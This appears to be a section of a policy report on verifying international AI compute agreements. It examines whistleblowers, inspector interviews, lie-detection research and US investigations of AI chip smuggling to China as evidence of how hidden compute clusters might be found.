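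Some AI employees have nevertheless spoken out despite the risk to themselves. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to promise this, although he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

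One disclosure came close to the kind a Verifier would want, because an insider correctly reported an unapproved use of an advanced model. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had. But the report became public about a year and a half after the test, when the model had long been on general release.

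### Private interviews in Iraq

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave inspectors about the strongest interview rights any inspection body has had. They could question any Iraqi in private, wherever they chose, and take interviewees abroad with their families. Iraq had to comply or face "serious consequences".

On 27 January 2003 the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that his staff had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews. All 11 had refused, and would speak only at the offices of the Iraqi directorate that dealt with the inspectors or with an Iraqi official in the room. A week earlier, Iraq had promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. Three people agreed just before Blix returned to Baghdad on 8 February, but on 14 February he reported that nobody had agreed since. By 7 March the inspectors had asked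 38 people and 10 had agreed, seven of them in the previous week.

The scientists who agreed to interviews did so when Iraq most needed to appear cooperative, which suggests that the government was deciding who would talk. Some scientists also asked to record their interviews. A recording protects the interviewee from misquotation, but it also lets a government check that its employee said nothing disloyal.

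Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Saddam Hussein had threatened scientists with death if they revealed anything. Iraq had no banned weapons programs for the scientists to reveal, but many people took their refusals to be interviewed as a sign of guilt. The scientists had good reason to refuse whether or not there was a secret, so their refusals were almost no evidence of one. Their agreement would have been equally poor evidence of innocence, since a government that told scientists to attend might also have told them what to say.

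Blix concluded that undue influence was hard to rule out in interviews inside Iraq, and planned to ask for interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March, before any took place. Blix had never been enthusiastic about interviews abroad, and said in December that the UN was not going to abduct anyone or run a "defection agency". A scientist could take a spouse and children abroad but probably not parents, siblings and cousins, whom the government could still punish.

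A compute agreement could avoid part of this problem by making private interviews routine for everyone on a list, like the proposed visits to the whistleblower office. The Prover could still coach people or punish them for what it suspected they had said.

### Telling lies from truth

If the Prover does coach its staff, the success of interviews depends on what Baker and colleagues call the accomplices' ability to lie undetected. Most people lie well enough to fool an ordinary listener. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which nearly 25,000 people judged whether someone was lying, without special equipment or other evidence. These people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of true statements.

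An inspector with that skill would learn almost nothing from an interviewee's manner. The inspector would suspect 47 percent of the liars but also 39 percent of the honest people. If 5 percent of interviewees were lying, someone under suspicion would have only a 6 percent chance of being a liar.

Interviewers do much better when they can compare answers. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij et al., 2009) describes an experiment in which some pairs of people had eaten lunch together in a restaurant and others only pretended they had. The interviewer questioned each person separately. The liars' answers matched their partners' well enough on questions they had expected, such as what they had done there, but less well when the interviewer asked about the restaurant's layout or told them to draw it. Judging by how well the answers matched, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80 percent of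 the pairs.

This supports separately questioning the manager, engineer and technician who claim that their chips stood idle for repairs. However, the method works because liars don't expect the questions, and the proposed agreements would limit inspectors to topics that both sides know in advance. Inspectors could still ask unexpected questions if the agreement listed topics without fixing the wording. For example, if "maintenance of declared chips" were a listed topic, an inspector could ask for a sketch of where the repair crew had put the broken parts.

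It also helps interviewers to have evidence that the interviewee doesn't know about. Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, trained Swedish police recruits to ask for a suspect's full account before revealing what they already knew. Trained recruits correctly judged whether mock suspects were lying 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for untrained recruits. The suspects were students, some of whom had stolen a wallet as part of the experiment, so a state's engineers would presumably be better prepared.

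UN inspectors used a similar approach in Iraq in the 1990s, with more success than Blix's staff had later. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, but hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the officials could not account for some 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995, after months of questioning, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons program. It still denied having filled any weapons until after a senior official defected that August.

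The inspectors succeeded because they had import figures that Iraq's explanation could not account for, so they didn't need to read anyone's face or win their trust. AI chips also pass through suppliers who keep records, so an inspector who knew how many chips a company had bought could check the company's explanation in the same way.

The polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions, does not detect lies reliably enough to make other methods unnecessary. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a review of the evidence by the US National Research Council (2003), found that tests about a specific incident could separate liars from truthful people well above chance, though far from perfectly, if nobody had trained them to beat the test. This finding did not extend to screening a whole workforce. To illustrate, the council considered two ways of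 setting the pass mark at a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, assuming a test more accurate than the evidence for screening justified.

| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient, to spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 |

Under the strict setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail the polygraph is a spy. Under the lenient setting, about one in 20 is, but most of the spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

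A security agency needs to find every spy, but a Verifier has a somewhat easier task because a single accomplice may lead it to a hidden cluster. With the lenient setting, each accomplice has a 20 percent chance of failing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten fails is 89 percent. But an innocent Prover with 10,000 employees would produce about 39 failures, so the Verifier could not tell from 41 failures that anything was wrong. It would have to investigate all 41 people, which would require the Prover's permission. A state could also train its accomplices to pass.

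AI has not clearly solved the problem of detecting lies. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, asked AI models to judge whether recorded statements were true. In one setting modeled on interrogations, the models recognized about 86 percent of lies but only 20 percent of true statements, because they judged most statements to be lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, they would be right 53 percent of the time, about the same as human judges. Newer models may do better, but a Verifier should see them tested on people with strong reasons to lie before trusting them.

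### When the employer is a state

The corporate evidence applies best when a company breaks the agreement without its government's knowledge. The government would then want the information, and its courts would protect the person who provided it. If the state is cheating, it can watch, vet and punish the people who might report it.

Reality Winner's case shows that surveillance can identify a leaker even in a democracy. In 2017 Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to a news site, The Intercept. A reporter showed the government a copy, which made the search for the source easier. The agency checked its records and found that six people had printed the report and that one of them had emailed the site from a work computer. The FBI arrested Winner two days before the story appeared, and she received a sentence of more than five years. The proposed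 office visits would create no such records, as long as everyone attends and nobody carries documents out.

Vetting reduces the number of people who might talk, but not to zero. Six of the 30 whistleblowers in the case studies came from intelligence work, where agencies screen staff for loyalty. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues saw the same things and said nothing.

A few people have revealed their own states' secret weapons programs. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, worked for 26 years at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons. In 1991 and 1992 he told the press that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agents while Moscow was negotiating a ban on such weapons. The authorities jailed him and tried him in secret, then dropped the case in 1994 after protests from abroad. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear center at Dimona, gave photographs of it to the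 Sunday Times in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Mirzayanov and Vanunu were right on the main points and acted from conviction, as most of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have done. So the finding about moral motives may well hold for state employees too. But the two men's disclosures came years after the programs began. Mirzayanov spoke out while the Soviet state was collapsing, and Vanunu after he had lost his job and left the country. A Verifier could not have counted on either of them to stop a six-month project.

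The evidence on rewards is less likely to carry over. An American nurse who reports false bills can expect to live openly on the reward, but an engineer who informs on a repressive state may have to flee before doing so. The state can also offer its own rewards. Under rules from 2022, China's Ministry of State Security can pay more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an especially valuable report about a threat to national security. A colleague who noticed the engineer's doubts could report them for that money at no risk.

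Legal protection for whistleblowers carries over least well to AI compute agreements. California's law covers reports to American officials and to superiors, but not to a foreign Verifier. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, and a government would most likely run a secret project in one of these areas.

Interviews that check answers against independent records should hold up best under the change of employer, because they don't require anyone to be brave. Iraq's officials were loyal, or at least frightened, but they still could not reconcile 39 tonnes of growth medium with their story. The Prover can rehearse its staff and falsify its own accounts, but it has much less control over a foreign supplier's sales figures. If the Prover can make its own chips or buy them through smugglers, the inspector will have fewer reliable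 figures to ask about.

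## What chip export controls show about tracing compute

Smugglers already supply China with AI chips, and the American effort to stop them is the closest thing to a real test of tracing compute. Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to ship its most advanced AI chips to China. To enforce that rule, officials must find out where chips went after the first sale. They use tips, sales records, inspections, interviews and intelligence, often without help from whoever holds the chips. A Verifier looking for a hidden cluster would do much the same job.

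### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), an American think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Its next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

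The method multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. Both inputs came from news reports and were very uncertain. The model allowed for 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) offers a newer estimate, from a research organization that tracks AI computing. It converts all chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, and approaches the total from two directions:

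1. **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had reported. The median was about 530,000.
2. **Resale.** It updated the CNAS calculation of dealers and sales, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was about 700,000.

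Blending the two gave 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The table gives all three estimates as Epoch AI converted or reported them.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
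| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's range is narrower partly because it averaged two uncertain estimates, which automatically narrows the range. The same chips may appear in both of Epoch AI's calculations, and it can't tell how many do.

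Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that anyone notices. Epoch AI assumed this share was probably between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. If 200,000 of the allegedly smuggled chips reached China, the total would be 250,000 if 80 percent of smuggling is noticed and 2 million if only 10 percent is. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate isn't new evidence of how well investigators detect smuggling.

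The assumption may also be too generous for a compute agreement. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments, which raises the share eventually detected. But a Verifier needs to know about the chips while they are still training the forbidden model.

The ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for about 260 clusters if an agreement sets its threshold at 5,000 H100s, or six if it sets the threshold at 200,000. The smuggled chips go to many buyers, so probably few of these clusters exist. But a Verifier with estimates this wide could not rule out a large hidden cluster by subtracting the known chips from the total.

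Trade statistics provide a partial check that doesn't depend on insiders. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But mismatched customs records can have other causes, and a state hiding its own cluster could leave the imports out of its statistics.

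### What the prosecutions reveal

The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Three cases illustrate the range.

The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used so many servers, and most went on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Officials evidently knew something was wrong long before the indictment made the allegations public, because the Commerce Department had already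 put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company.

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said the company's exports and attempted exports ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in this case and says the plea deal indicates that they reached China.

The third case involves ALX Solutions, a California company that Epoch AI links to about 1,600 H100s. Prosecutors say its two operators exported controlled technology from October 2022 to July 2025. The company shipped goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from Hong Kong and mainland China. A finance officer would be well placed to notice such a mismatch, as would an inspector with access to both shipping and payment records.

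Neither of the smaller cases would clearly count as large-scale under a compute agreement, but a Prover could combine many such shipments in one building. The alleged ALX scheme also lasted nearly three years, several times longer than a training run.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the research firm TechInsights examined an AI chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei and concluded that TSMC had apparently made it. TSMC then reported the violation to the American authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. Despite TSMC's huge workforce, the warning came from outside the company. Its staff may not have known whom the chips were for, just as an electrician may not know that the building he is wiring is undeclared.

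The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company on which investigators have tried nearly every method a Verifier might use. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described the investigation in a joint statement in November. It began in 2024, after "proactive monitoring" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*) picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

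Bloomberg reporters found a discrepancy like the logistics manager's missing 4,000 chips, but larger. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in storage or in transit, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of early December, about two years after the investigation began, no charges against the company appear to be public.

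Intelligence has not settled the matter either. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that US officials disagree about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited Alice Huang, and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Politics may also have slowed the inquiry, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, but the Commerce and Justice departments' joint statement presents the investigation as continuous.

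The case also shows how little a manufacturer may know about where its products end up. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had found "no diversion" of chips to China (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). A year later he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He still said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He explained that the chips disappear somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

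Together, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Neither set of allegations appears to have been through a trial. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the total computing power publicly alleged to have been diverted would fall by well over a third.

On-site inspections don't always prevent smuggling, because they show where chips are on the day and somebody can move them the following week. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted and resold.

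### The claims about DeepSeek

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. The United States did not allow Nvidia to ship those chips to China. According to *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* in The Straits Times, the official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how the company had obtained them.

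The official released no evidence, which may have been necessary to protect sources and methods. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department didn't respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy objected to American export controls in general without addressing the claim. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that they were not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

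The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. That may be right, but it makes the accusation hard to disprove, because if outsiders find no such signs, DeepSeek might have removed them. Analysts made a similar mistake about the wall in the wrong place in Iraq. Chris McGuire, the former official who was doubtful about the September talks, nevertheless treated the claim as established and said that leading Chinese AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls.

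Researchers have since looked for such signs, and in November they reported traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This kind of evidence is more promising than an anonymous statement because other experts can in principle repeat the analysis without seeing any intelligence. But it indicates which type of chip was used, not where. Chinese companies can use Blackwells in overseas data centers, which was generally legal for much of this period.

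American officials had already worried that Chinese companies had used a related gap in the rules to acquire the chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new restrictions on remote access in November were meant to limit Chinese use of overseas data centers. A compute agreement would need to settle from the start whether chips count against the country where they are located or the country whose company uses them. Otherwise, the two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether there was a violation.

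### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a reward program for people who report export violations. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In June it was pending in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

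The reward program bill does not appear to have passed the House as of early December 2026. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Lawmakers from both parties are trying to attach other chip export measures to the annual defense bill (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), and the reward program might be able to pass as part of that bill too.

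The program would closely follow the SEC's. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, describes the same percentages and the same $1 million threshold, applied to fines that the government collects. Whistleblowers would receive between $2 million and $6 million from a $20 million fine. The bill would also protect them from retaliation by their employers and create an online portal for reports.

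People who are not US citizens could claim the money. This is probably the most useful feature for tracing chips, because many of the people who see chips change hands are warehouse workers, brokers and technicians in Southeast Asia and China. But American employment law would do little to protect them, and a Chinese technician who reported a state project would face the dangers described earlier.

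The awards would also depend on fines that the government may never impose or collect. Lawfare reports that export officials are reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about the violation. A shell company set up only to pass on servers may have no money left by the time anyone fines it. Until the program exists, chip controls can't show how much rewards would increase reporting, let alone reporting against a state.

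### Traders and states

Smugglers have to find customers, which makes them easier to notice than a government would be. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 dealers in 2024 and contacted 25 of them. The dealers had little reason to hide, because selling these chips is legal in China. A state building its own secret cluster wouldn't need to advertise, and could punish anyone who talked to a reporter. The prosecutions also cover only schemes that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many careful ones succeeded.

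In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. A hidden cluster puts thousands of chips in one place with a large power supply, whereas smugglers can sell a few dozen at a time to different buyers. China also never agreed to the export controls and doesn't declare its chips to the United States. Under an agreement, inspectors could check the declared number of chips against suppliers' records and ask to see the chips again a month later. The American experience is therefore a fairer test of what intelligence and company records can achieve without the Prover's help than of a full verification system.

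American investigators also have an advantage that a future Verifier might lack. Nvidia is an American company, so the investigators could ask it for Megaspeed's purchase records and expect to receive them. If China made enough advanced chips of its own, the Prover would hold the records of the first sale.
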